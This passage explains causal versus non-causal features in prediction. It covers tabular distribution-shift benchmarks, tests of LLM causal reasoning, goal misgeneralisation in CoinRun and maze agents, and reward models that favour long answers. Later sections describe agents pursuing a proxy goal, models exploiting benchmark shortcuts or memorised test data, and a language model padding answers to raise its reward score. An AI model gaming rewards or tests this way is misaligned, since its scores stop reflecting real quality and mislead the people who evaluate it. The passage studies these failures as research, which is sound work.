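Nastl and Hardt also tried methods that look for causal or invariant features automatically. They ran IRM, REx (the penalty on differences in average error proposed by Krueger and colleagues) and three related methods on the eight tasks that had enough training groups. None did better than an ordinary model using the arguably causal features. Their accuracy was usually between that of ordinary models using the causal set and those using the arguably causal set. The methods may have found similar features, or they may just not have predicted very well.

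The PC algorithm was run on 14 tasks and returned causes for four of them, shown below. Invariant causal prediction was applicable to six tasks and returned causes for one.

| Task | Causes according to PC | Causes according to invariant causal prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Food stamps | children in the household, public health insurance | none, because every set fails |
| Income | weekly hours, age, occupation, insurance through an employer | none, because every set fails |
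| Unemployment | occupation, recent work | recent work, relation to the head of the household |
| Diabetes | high blood pressure | not applicable, with only one training group |

Several of these arrows seem to point the wrong way. Nastl and Hardt consider having worked recently a result of employment status, and high blood pressure a result of diabetes. In a preliminary trial on 1,000 records, another method listed being born in South Dakota as the only cause of unemployment. The researchers didn't pursue that method.

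Invariant causal prediction rejected every set of features on four of the six tasks it was tried on. This suggests that the groups differ in ways the recorded features don't account for, which would also break the assumptions behind using causal features. The evidence isn't conclusive, because with a large survey the test can reject a set over differences too small to matter for prediction.

The researchers may have put some features in the wrong group, so they repeated the comparison after removing causal features one at a time, and after adding single features to the arguably causal set. They also tried 500 random subsets of the features on each of 14 tasks. A subset did clearly better than the full set on only one task, predicting whether a student would solve a problem in an online learning tool. All the subsets that did better left out the skill that the problem tested, such as rounding.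 The mix of skills differed greatly between the training schools and the new ones. That skill surely influences whether a student solves the problem, so in this task it helped to remove a causal feature.

### The reply

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, argue that these results don't contradict causal theory. They examined income, voting and public health insurance, three of the tasks with the largest gaps between causal features and all features. They took plots from the original paper's appendix, which show how much each feature's relation to the target differs between the training and test groups, and coloured in the causal features.

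Many of the supposedly causal features had some of the least stable relations. For income, these included race and place of birth. For public health insurance, they included age and difficulties with vision or thinking. Many features outside the causal sets hardly changed. A model with all features could rely on these stable ones, so Machlanski and colleagues are not surprised that it did better. They conclude that Nastl and Hardt either mislabelled some features or missed confounders.

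An unstable relation between a feature and the target doesn't prove that someone labelled the feature wrongly. In causal theory, the target's relation to *all* its direct causes taken together should be stable, but its relation to each cause separately may vary. Age, for example, is a cause of admission to the ride, but its relation to admission differs between the two parks.

Machlanski and colleagues also criticise the original study for not checking stability before choosing the features. But the plots compare the training groups with the test group, which a developer can't do before having data from the new group. Until then, the developer can only compare the training groups with each other, as invariant causal prediction does.

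To show when causal features do help, Machlanski and colleagues ran a simulation with the equation

y = a·x + s·b·r + noise,

where x is the causal feature and r stands for the non-causal ones. In training, s is 1. When s was still 1 in the test data, the model with all features did better, and when s was −1, the causal model did.

The errors are easy to calculate if there is a single r, x and r are unrelated, and b and the variances of r and the noise are all 1. A model that uses only x misses r's contribution, so its expected squared error is s² + 1. A model that uses all features predicts as if s were still 1, so its expected squared error is (1 − s)² + 1.

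| s in the new data | Causal feature only | All features |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 2 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
| −1 (reversed) | 2 | 5 |

In this example the relation needn't reverse for the causal model to do better. It only has to lose more than half its strength.

However, the simulation's equation calculates y from r, so if we read it as a mechanism, r is also a cause of y, and its effect changes sign in the test data. On that reading, the experiment compares a stable cause with an unstable one. It shows that relying on unstable relations is risky, which Nastl and Hardt don't dispute, but not that non-causal relations are the unstable ones.

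Both papers accept the worst-case theorem and agree that real datasets often don't meet its conditions. Nastl and Hardt show that on ordinary surveys and hospital records, deleting features that experts don't consider causal lowers accuracy without making models more robust. This is strong evidence against the advice to keep only causal features, but weak evidence about what would happen if the data contained every direct cause. Machlanski and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for the result, based on three tasks, but no real dataset on which causal features do better. Nastl and Hardt think it is up to supporters of causal methods to provide one.

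They also suggest why using all the features works so well. If the groups differ only in how common each combination of features is, the probability of the target given all the features is the same in every group. The best predictor for one group is then the best for all of them, whether or not the features are causes. Standard models often come close to the best predictor on tables with few columns, so improving the fit may be enough to generalise well.

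Causal effects can also differ between places. Nastl and Hardt mention research in which smaller classes seem to have improved results in Tennessee but had much less effect in California. They write that social scientists generally see no reason to expect causal relations to be universal.

### Do the benchmarks contain the right shifts?

Earlier work on images found similar results. Nastl and Hardt report that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared methods for generalising to new environments in 2020, including IRM and REx, and found none systematically better than ordinary training. *A Causal Inspired Early-Branching Structure for Domain Generalization* (2024) gives figures for a collection of art, clip art, product pictures and real photographs. CORAL, in the last row, makes the features' distributions more alike across environments.

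| Method | Art | Clip art | Product | Real | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 52.2% | 48.7% | 69.9% | 71.7% | 60.6% |
| IRM | 49.7% | 46.8% | 67.5% | 68.1% | 58.0% |
| REx | 51.1% | 47.4% | 69.0% | 70.5% | 59.5% |
| Group DRO | 52.6% | 48.2% | 69.9% | 71.5% | 60.6% |
| CORAL | 55.1% | 49.7% | 71.8% | 73.1% | 62.4% |

In every column of this table, IRM and REx perform worse than ordinary training and CORAL performs best, even though it risks losing information about a direct cause.

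The theory behind these methods concerns the worst case, so accuracy in the worst environment is a more natural way to judge them than average accuracy. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports that its causally motivated method was only competitive on average but had the highest accuracy in the worst environment. It also calls for more real datasets that show worst-case behaviour. In the table above, IRM is still behind in the worst case, by two percentage points on clip art, the hardest category for both methods.

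Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo raise a more general objection in a 2024 workshop paper cited by Machlanski and colleagues. They argue that many benchmarks can't test whether causal features generalise better, because the misleading correlations in those benchmarks don't reverse in the test environment. The coloured digits do contain such a reversal, but in the second park, adding age to the inaccurate camera's reading still helps, so a benchmark based on that park would favour using all the features.

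Dismissing causal methods because of benchmarks like that would be unfair. But choosing only datasets with reversals would also be misleading. A hospital deciding what to use needs to know how much causal features help when a reversal happens and how often reversals happen, and those datasets would show only the first.

Simulations have the same limitation. In *Can predictive models be used for causal inference?*, Pichler and Hartig (2023) simulated predicting lung cancer from smoking, diet and lung volume. They trained three types of model on an imaginary observational study and applied them to an imaginary randomised trial. Lung volume was a collider, so including it distorted the estimated effect of smoking. Including it improved predictions in the observational study, but models with only smoking and diet did better in the trial, where the selection of participants had removed some of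 the old correlations. The researchers designed the trial to break those correlations, so the result clearly illustrates how selecting causal features can help, but it isn't evidence about real patients.

Another of their simulations gives a practical reason to leave out proxies even when the direct cause is available. Two features had a correlation of 0.9, but only one influenced the target. (Age and height in the roller coaster example have a correlation of 0.89.) Random forests, which combine many decision trees, attributed some importance to the feature with no influence. They hide some features at random each time they divide the data, so a tree has to use age when height is hidden. Boosted trees made the same mistake to a lesser degree. A neural network avoided it except when the researchers trained it with dropout, a common technique that also hides information at random.

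*Disentangled Double Machine Learning for Accurate Causal Effect Estimation* (2026) tests causal selection by applying a new version of double machine learning to texts that express positive or negative opinions. The texts come from four domains, each with about 2,000 examples and 400 features. The method estimates every feature's effect on the label in one domain and keeps the features with the largest effects. The researchers then test a classifier that uses only these features on the other three domains, which gives 12 combinations. Even a good score would be hard to credit to causal features, because a writer's opinion presumably influences the choice of words, so the words are more likely to be effect features.

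Nastl and Hardt describe a more promising case, a 2019 study by Nestor and colleagues. The study trained models on intensive-care data from 2001 and 2002 and tested them on later years. The models' accuracy dropped sharply in 2008, when the hospital changed its information system. Accuracy stayed surprisingly high when the researchers first grouped different measurements of the same bodily quantity into concepts defined by experts. Nastl and Hardt say this could support causal modelling if the concepts reflect causal relations. A simpler explanation is that the new system recorded the same quantities under different names or in different ways. Grouping them would then make the records consistent without requiring any knowledge of what causes death.

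### When nobody measured the causes

In the hospital mortality task, a strict choice of causal features leaves out any measure of how ill the patient is. Nastl and Hardt called five features causal: age, sex, ethnicity, height and weight. The records contain thousands of other measurements, but most of these are signs of the patient's condition. Nastl and Hardt put the most important vital signs in the arguably causal set because doctors use them to choose a treatment, although they are also proxies for health.

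*Causal Information Splitting* (Mazaheri, Mastakouri and colleagues, 2023) studies the extreme case, in which all the target's direct causes and effects are hidden and the data contain only their proxies. In this setting, no set of features has exactly the same relation to the target in every environment. The best one can do is reduce how much the environment still matters once the features are known.

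Proxies for a hidden cause can help with this. In a simplified version of their model, each proxy either reveals everything about the hidden cause, with probability α, or nothing. With k such proxies, the chance that none reveals it is

(1 − α)ᵏ,

and the environment's remaining influence through that cause is proportional to this number. If α is 0.6, one proxy leaves 40% of the influence, two leave 16% and three leave about 6%. Deleting proxies because they aren't causes would make the model *less* robust.

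The same happens at the roller coaster. Suppose the park adds a second inaccurate camera, whose errors are as large as the first one's and independent of them. The weight on age in the best estimate of height then falls from one half to one third, and the average of the two cameras' readings gets the rest.

| Expected squared error (cm²) | One camera and age | Two cameras and age |
|---|---|---|
| First park | 18 | 12 |
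| Second park, children 6 cm shorter | 27 | 16 |
| Increase | 9 | 4 |

The second reading is also just a proxy, but it makes the estimate more accurate at both parks and less dependent on where the children live.

Other proxies do harm because they reveal hidden variables that are effects of the target and also change between environments, as ride photos do when the shop raises its prices. These proxies can bring the environment's influence into the prediction. Many proxies contain information about both stable and unstable hidden variables, and Mazaheri and colleagues call such proxies ambiguous.

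To tell the kinds apart, they start with a few proxies whose kind is already known. They then check which other proxies are associated with these among cases with the same outcome. For ambiguous proxies, they train models on additional prediction tasks to extract the stable part. They tested the method on US census data from before and after the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, which changed many of the relationships between people's circumstances and their incomes. The method improved income predictions in most of the states tested.

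This is one of the few positive results on real data, though it comes from choosing and processing proxies rather than from using direct causes. The theory also makes strong assumptions, for example that the hidden variables don't directly influence one another and that the proxies don't either.

Machlanski and colleagues add that even a cause that somebody did measure may be of little use for prediction if the measurement is noisy.

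### When experts disagree about the causes

Obesity raises the risk of diabetes, and insulin treatment can lead to weight gain. A causal graph has no loops, so it would need separate variables for weight before and after the diagnosis. A survey that records weight only once doesn't provide both. This is why so many of the diabetes features are only arguably causal.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as a cause. Nastl and Hardt treat sex as a cause but note an active debate about whether something nobody can change through an intervention qualifies. In the blood pressure task, they classify cancer as an effect, though they describe high blood pressure and cancer as so closely entangled that the relation between them has become its own research field.

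The same feature can also change category when the question changes slightly. The researchers classed marital status as causal in the tasks about food stamps and poverty, arguably causal for unemployment, and neither for personal income, where they found no obvious direct link. There may be good reasons for this, such as that a spouse's earnings count towards household income but not one's own. But another team could reasonably have sorted the features differently.

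The repeated comparisons with single features added or removed suggest that a few disputed labels wouldn't change the overall result. The researchers could still have missed several important causes on the same task, and experts can't label features that nobody recorded.

### Not knowing which shift will come

Even a correct causal graph doesn't show which part of it will change. Nastl and Hardt simulated seven kinds of shift, affecting the target, causes, effects, other correlated features or their confounders. Using all the features worked best unless the shift was strong and affected only the effect features, in which case causal features did better.

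A developer therefore has to consider how likely each shift is. Suppose the park's owners plan to use one camera at a new site. They think children there are either as tall for their age as those at the first park or 12 cm shorter, with an even chance of each.

| Weight on the reading | Error if heights are the same | Error if children are 12 cm shorter | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 18 | 54 | 36 |
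| 3/4 | 22.5 | 31.5 | 27 |
| 1 (reading alone) | 36 | 36 | 36 |

On average, ignoring age is no better than relying on it as much as at the first park, and giving it an intermediate weight is better than either. If the owners considered the shorter children unlikely, the best weight would be closer to one half. Someone has to estimate these probabilities from knowledge of the new site, or collect data there, because the first park's records can't provide them.

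### Choosing what to predict

Changing the target can change which features are causes. In the online learning task, the target is whether a student solves a problem correctly at the first attempt. The software marks an attempt as incorrect if the student asks for a hint first, so asking for a hint is a direct cause of the recorded result. But if a teacher wants to know whether the student understands rounding, asking for a hint is more likely to be a sign of not understanding it than a cause of it.

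The diabetes task has a similar complication because its target is a diagnosis, not the disease itself. Nastl and Hardt count sex as a cause partly because pregnancy can reveal metabolic problems a woman already had. In such cases, pregnancy affects whether she is diagnosed but didn't cause the problem.

In the roller coaster example so far, the target has been admission, which height directly causes because the attendant decides by height. A park that wanted to predict safety would need a different causal graph. Suppose, for illustration, that a child is safe if the restraint fits and the child is mature enough to stay seated. Body proportions may affect the fit more than total height does, and height does not directly affect maturity. Height would then be partly or entirely a proxy for what makes a child safe.

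How well height works as a proxy for maturity would depend on the population. Suppose that children under six are too immature for the ride, however tall they are. At the first park, only 1.3% of the children who are at least 120 cm tall are under six, so the height limit keeps nearly all the immature children out. At a third park, where children are 6 cm taller at every age, the figure is 6.2%. The height rule would still predict admission perfectly there, but a much larger share of the children it let in would be unsafe on the ride.

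The third park could fix this by adding a minimum age of six to the height limit. Age would be useful even if height were measured perfectly, because it contains information about maturity that height doesn't.

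## Do large language models and trained agents learn causes or correlates?

Large language models learn by predicting text, much of which is about causes, so a model can answer that age influences height, and not the reverse, without data on either. Working out the direction of causation from a table with unlabelled columns takes a different ability. For an agent, it also matters whether its behaviour depends on what causes success or on something that usually accompanies it. A system can have one of these abilities and lack the others, so each needs its own test.

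### Causal facts learned from text

Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, argue that language models recite causal knowledge rather than infer it. Their example is altitude and temperature. A person could learn that altitude influences temperature by measuring both in many places and applying a causal discovery method such as LiNGAM, or by reading on Wikipedia that it gets colder higher up. Only the first involves inferring the relationship from measurements.

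No number of observations can settle a causal question without causal assumptions. Language models learn from text that they only observe, yet they often answer causal questions correctly. Zečević and colleagues suggest that they can do this because the text already contains the causal facts. Scientists made the assumptions and ran the experiments, and the model only has to learn which statements go together. It will learn false statements in the same way, which would explain why its answers are sometimes wrong.

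This shows that a correct answer isn't evidence that the model inferred it from data, but the answer is no less useful. In their own framework, a model counts as causal with respect to a question if it gives the right answer about an intervention, wherever that answer came from. Most people also know from reading, not from experiments, that smoking causes cancer. The difference between recalling an answer and inferring it from data matters when a question is about something nobody has written down.

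In 2023, Kıcıman and colleagues reported strong results for language models on cause–effect pairs such as age and height. A language model can use the variables' names, whereas the additive noise method has only their values. A model that merely repeats causal facts from its training text would also be expected to do well on such pairs, so these results don't contradict Zečević and colleagues.

One way to separate the two abilities is to replace the variables' names with meaningless labels. Yu and Zhou (2026) did this in *Caliper*, using CLadder, a program released in 2023 that generates yes/no questions about causes. Each question describes a small causal graph, gives some probabilities and asks, for example, whether a treatment would make an outcome more likely. Yu and Zhou changed "smoking" to "X1", "cancer" to "X2" and so on, and left the rest of the question alone, so the correct answer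 stayed the same. The table shows the average accuracy of five small models, where guessing would score about 50%.

| Type of question | With real names | With placeholders |
|---|---|---|
| What do we observe? | 50.8% | 51.2% |
| What would an intervention do? | 61.8% | 54.2% |
| What would have happened otherwise? | 56.0% | 53.4% |

The models lost most of their advantage over guessing on questions about interventions. The loss was largest for familiar subjects, at 21 percentage points for stories about vaccines and 12 for smoking. Nine larger models, some from 2025 and 2026, lost an average of 6.7 points on the same type of question.

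Yu and Zhou argue that the placeholders didn't simply make the questions harder to read, because accuracy on the observational questions didn't fall. But the models were already guessing on those, so harder wording wouldn't have lowered their accuracy. Yu and Zhou also report much larger drops in accuracy on two other benchmarks, where they replaced every noun. Those benchmarks test everyday knowledge, and a person couldn't answer many of the questions without the nouns either.

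The larger models also had to answer without writing out any reasoning. The results are good evidence that such answers rely on familiar names, but we can't infer much from them about models that work through a problem first.

### Inferring causes from stated correlations

Jin, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?*, built a test, Corr2Cause, in which knowledge of the world is no help. Every item lists the correlations and independences among two to six variables known only by letters, then makes a causal claim. The model has to decide whether the claim follows. One item goes roughly like this:

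- There is a closed system of three variables, A, B and C.
- A correlates with C, and B correlates with C, but A is independent of B.
- Claim: A directly affects C.

The claim follows because C must be a collider, like measured height in the earlier example with insoles and age. "Closed" means that there are no hidden variables, which could otherwise explain the correlation between A and C. If the item had only two variables, A and B, and the only premise was that they correlate, it would not follow that A affects B, because B could affect A instead. In general, a claim counts as valid only if it is true in every Markov equivalent graph.

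About 85% of the claims in the test set are invalid, so a model could be right that often by always answering "no". Jin and colleagues therefore used the F1 score for valid claims, which is zero for such a model. Random guessing scores 20. None of the 17 models they tried did well. GPT-4 scored 29, and the best model, which is much smaller than GPT-4, scored 33.

Training on more than 200,000 examples raised the best model's score to 95. But its score fell to 55 when the researchers reworded the claims, for instance by writing "directly affects" instead of "directly causes", and to 68 when they renamed the variables from A, B, C to Z, Y, X. Another model dropped from 94 to 32 after the renaming. Certain phrases and letters were correlated with invalid claims in the training data, and the models had apparently learned those patterns as shortcuts.

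Later models did much better without this training. Sgouritsa, Aglietti and colleagues (2024), in *Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation*, guided models through the PC algorithm one question at a time, passing each answer to the next step. This helped all five models they tried, and the results held up when they changed the names and wording. Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar (2025), in *Causal Reasoning in Pieces*, tested two reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They described the whole algorithm in one prompt, then tried a separate prompt for each of four stages.

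| Model and prompt | Share of "valid" answers that were right | Share of valid claims found | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023), question only | 21% | 48% | 29 |
| DeepSeek-R1, one prompt with the steps | 53% | 82% | 65 |
| o3-mini, one prompt with the steps | 70% | 63% | 66 |
| DeepSeek-R1, four prompts | 73% | 88% | 80 |
| o3-mini, four prompts | 91% | 78% | 84 |

Some of the improvement over GPT-4 must come from the prompts, since GPT-4 didn't receive the steps. The successors to the two reasoning models may score higher still.

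These scores show that a language model can carry out most of a causal discovery procedure when given a description of it. An ordinary program that runs the PC algorithm would get every item right, because the items state the independences without error. With real data, the harder part is establishing which variables are independent, which Corr2Cause does not test.

### Have the models seen the test?

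Corr2Cause and CLadder have both been public since 2023, so newer models may have trained on them. In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) generated 9,866 new questions with CLadder's program and found that current reasoning models regularly get over 90% of them right. The models can't have memorised these questions, but they may have learned patterns that the program puts into every set it produces.

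Many CLadder questions about the effect of a treatment have such a pattern. A model can answer nearly all of them by comparing the first two probabilities in the text and checking whether the question contains "increase" or "decrease". In a park version, the text might state that 25% of six-year-olds and 63% of seven-year-olds get on the ride, and the question might be whether waiting a year would increase a child's chance. Comparing the two numbers gives the right answer here, but the same comparison would give the wrong answer for shoe size, which doesn't affect admission. Questions where the comparison misleads must be rare in CLadder, since the shortcut works so well.

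Clarke and colleagues trained a random forest on superficial features of the text, and it scored 87% across all question types. They also trained four open language models that had probably never seen CLadder. The models scored between 52% and 64% before training, and all passed 80% after 2,000 examples and 94% after 16,000. Models of very different sizes improved at about the same rate, which suggests they were learning something simple.

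The researchers then deleted the background conditions and the description of the causal graph from the questions. Without these, the answer no longer follows from the text, yet five leading models lost only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

Clarke and colleagues conclude that the models most likely learned the patterns from copies of CLadder in their training data. Outsiders can't check this, and the last result has another possible explanation. A careful reasoner who knew only the figures for six- and seven-year-olds would probably also answer, correctly, that waiting helps, so a model that does well without the graph may still use the graph when it is there. Questions in which the graph changes the answer, like the one about shoes, would be a better test. However, Clarke and colleagues also report that models with high scores on CLadder do no better than guessing on CounterBench, a newer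 test with similar questions. That is hard to explain if the models have a general skill.

*METER* (2026) gives models a passage of text with each question and, as another precaution against memorisation, excludes questions that models could answer without the passage. On the remaining questions, irrelevant details easily misled the models when they had to identify causal relations, and their answers about interventions and counterfactuals often weren't faithful to the passage. The questions come from four public datasets, so the filter reduces the risk of memorisation but doesn't remove it.

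### Language models as a source of arrows

A language model that only repeats causal claims from its training text could still be useful to a discovery algorithm. The PC algorithm needed one outside fact, that height can't change a child's age, to direct every arrow in the chain age – height – admission – photo. A language model could supply that fact after reading the column names.

A mistake would spread just as far. Suppose the model suggests an arrow from photo to admission because a photo proves a child was on the ride. The algorithm would then have to point the next arrow from admission to height and the last from height to age, reversing the whole chain. A researcher can limit the damage by using the model's suggestions only where the data leave the direction open, but that wouldn't help in this example because the data leave every direction open.

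It is also hard to measure how much the suggestions help. Most known graphs for real datasets have been published, so a language model may have seen them in training. Replacing the variable names with letters would prevent the model from recalling the graph, but it would also remove the only information the model can use. A convincing test needs systems whose graph was established after the model's training ended. Researchers would most like help with such systems, but a model that only repeats what it has read would help least there. For well-known variables, the model may mostly save an expert's time.

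### Can a model learn about causes just by reading?

AI safety researchers disagree about whether larger models and more text will be enough to avoid causal mistakes. The two parks illustrate the pessimistic argument. With equal numbers of records from each and no park names, the best prediction for a seven-year-old is 44%, which is wrong for both the first park (63%) and the second (25%). Collecting more records doesn't help. Including records from the park where the model will be used doesn't help either, unless the records identify that park or the mix of parks in the records happens to match the mix in use.

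Optimists reply that a large model can infer information missing from the records. Suppose a document lists ten seven-year-olds from one park, and six of them got in. If both parks were equally likely beforehand, the probability that this is the first park is now about 94%, and the best estimate of the next child's chance of getting in is 61%. A model that makes this prediction has in effect inferred the missing variable, the park. Pessimists reply that many hidden variables could fit the same documents, and that passive data can't always show which of them is real.

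Errors of this kind are more serious when a model makes decisions, because its actions are interventions and its training data may contain few interventions. A model that has learned only that admitted children have bigger shoes could recommend bigger shoes to a child who was turned away. But text also contains explanations of why correlation isn't causation, and reports of many experiments. Optimists point out that people also learn most of their science from books. The usual reply is that children learn about cause and effect before they read anything, by dropping things and seeing how their parents respond to what they do.

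A model might learn how to experiment by reading about other people's experiments. For example, it could be trained on records of families at hundreds of parks, each with its own entry rule. One family tries insoles, then a taller hat, then a different queue, and then repeats whatever worked. To predict how these records continue, the model has to learn that the families change one thing at a time and then act on the result. At a new park, it could follow the same strategy and discover a rule that appeared in none of the records. This is consistent with the principle that observation alone can't settle causal questions, because the records describe interventions made by other people, and the model makes its own once it is in use.

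However, imitation can lead a model to mistake its own actions for evidence. Suppose many families in the records already knew their park's rule and used insoles only where height mattered. A model that imitates them might choose insoles at random, then treat that choice as evidence that this park measures height. To avoid confusing setting a variable with observing one, the model has to treat its own past actions as interventions.

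Both sides therefore care how much practice in acting a model needs after training on text. If a little is enough, causal confusion is a temporary problem. Pessimists worry that further training on new data would only replace old misleading correlations with new ones. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 have since learned partly by reinforcement, trying things and receiving rewards, so we can't infer from their results what purely passive training would have achieved.

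### The agent that ran past the coin

Reinforcement doesn't guarantee that an agent will act on the right cause either. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The only reward is 10 points for touching the coin. In all 100,000 training levels, the coin was at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The researchers then put it in random places.

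The agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, where an agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but pursues a different goal from the one it was rewarded for.

Running to the end resembles age in the roller coaster example. In the training levels it really did bring a reward, because it led the agent to the coin, just as growing older makes a child taller. Touching the coin was the direct cause. The two goals agreed in every training level, so the rewards gave no reason to prefer one over the other, and running right was probably the easier rule to learn. (Richens and Everitt's theorem doesn't help here, because it covers only agents that cope with such changes.)

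Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* and counted how often several agents got the coin in 50,000 levels where it was placed at random.

| Agent | Got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves right, with random jumps | 55.5% |
| Trained with the coin at the end | 59.1% |
| Armstrong's method, pursuing both possible goals | 65.4% |
| Armstrong's method, after a person chose the goal | 71.7% |

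The trained agent missed the coin in about 41% of levels. An agent that ignores the coin often runs into it by accident, so the comparison with the first row is more informative. Training raised the rate of reaching the coin by less than four percentage points over that row, and the agent may have gained those points just by avoiding monsters and not getting stuck.

Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made the agent far less likely to run past it, and more random levels improved the result further. The original levels already differed in layout and obstacles, but this variety was not enough because the coin was always at the end of the level.

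In a maze game, a small amount of variety helped less. The agent was a mouse looking for cheese, which was always in the top right corner during training. When the researchers instead placed the cheese anywhere in a region around that corner, the mouse kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large.

### What the agents had learned

The CoinRun agent has one part that chooses actions and another, the critic, that estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic's estimates rose near the end of a level, and a visible coin made no significant difference to them. To find out whether both parts had learned the same goal, the researchers made the end wall permeable. The critic gave its highest estimates just before the wall, which it had learned to value. But the agent ran straight through the wall all 114 times it got there, because the part that chooses actions had learned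 to move right.

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) wanted the agent to ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations. They found signs that the agent's internal state doesn't represent the coin at all. If so, a coin in an unusual place wouldn't prompt the agent to ask for help.

The right goal isn't always obvious. Langosco's team also trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Colour and shape had always gone together in training, so either could have been the goal, and only the designers knew which they intended.

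Another game shows that even a real cause of reward can become a bad goal. The agent needed keys to open chests, and it received a reward only for opening a chest. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys, although half of them were useless.

### Choosing levels that separate the goals

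Designers who know which proxy to worry about can add levels like those with random coins. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes how to make better use of such levels when they are rare, by favouring levels where the agent has high regret, meaning its score falls far short of the best possible. A mouse that always runs to the corner has no regret when the cheese is there but a lot when it is elsewhere, so this training will show the mouse more levels with the cheese away from the corner.

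In one set of experiments, the rare levels placed the cheese only within a limited area around the corner, and each agent trained for 200 million steps. Agents that trained on an ordinary random mix of levels did badly in fully random mazes, whatever the size of that area. The methods that select levels increased the share of informative ones, but this reduced the problem in only some cases. These methods also need informative levels to select from, so they cannot separate seeking the cheese from going to the corner if every level has the cheese in the corner.

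Armstrong and colleagues start from that harder case, in which the training levels can't separate the goals. Their agent explored 50 of the new levels without receiving any rewards. The method compared these with the training levels and produced two possible goals, reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand side. A person looked at one picture for each and chose the coin. The agent then trained on the new levels, using its own estimate of the reward, and got the coin in 71.7% of them. That is a substantial gain from a single human choice, but the method belongs to a company and isn't public, and the agent had practised in the new setting while the ordinary agent hadn't.

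### Reward models and long answers

In CoinRun the reward itself was correct. Developers of language models often can't write down a correct reward, because no formula says how good an answer is. They train a second model, the reward model, to score answers, and then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. The reward model usually learns from comparisons in which people chose the better of two answers, A and B. A common assumption is that

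P(a person chooses A) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))),

where r is the reward model's score. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the choices as well as possible.

This is ordinary training, so anything that goes along with people's choices can affect the score. Good answers are often long, because they contain more information. An invented example shows what follows. Suppose that quality and length each vary with a standard deviation of 1 and have a correlation of 0.6. The reward model can read an answer only imperfectly, so its impression of the quality has an error that also has a standard deviation of 1. If everything follows bell curves, the best estimate of quality is

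0.39 × impression + 0.37 × length.

Its expected squared error is 0.39, compared with 0.50 for the best estimate that ignores length. Length is useful here for the same reason age was useful alongside the inaccurate height camera.

The language model then trains against this score. Improving an answer by one standard deviation without lengthening it raises the score by 0.39, while padding it by one standard deviation without improving it raises the score by 0.37 and is probably much easier. Padding is the equivalent of the insoles in the roller coaster example. As the language model pads more, length also becomes less correlated with quality, so the reward model becomes less accurate on the answers it is supposed to judge.

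One remedy is counterfactual data augmentation, in which a developer adds pairs of answers with the same content but different lengths and labels them as ties. With enough of these pairs, the reward model stops using length and relies only on its impression of each answer's quality. Padding an answer then no longer raises its score, but in the example the squared error on ordinary answers rises by 28%. Comparisons between a short, good answer and a long, poor one are especially informative, much as a random coin is, because people who prefer quality would choose the short answer and people who prefer length would choose the long one.

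The developer must already suspect length, and would need separate pairs for a flattering tone or neat formatting. Making such pairs is also harder than changing a child's age in a table, because removing a sentence may remove a step that the reader needed. The shorter answer is then worse, and "tie" is the wrong label.

If people prefer longer answers even when the extra words add nothing, length is a direct cause of their choices but not of quality. A reward model that learned the true causes of those choices would then reward length. One that ignored length would predict the choices less well but could be a better guide to quality, just as a rule for safe riding might have to differ from the rule the attendant applies.
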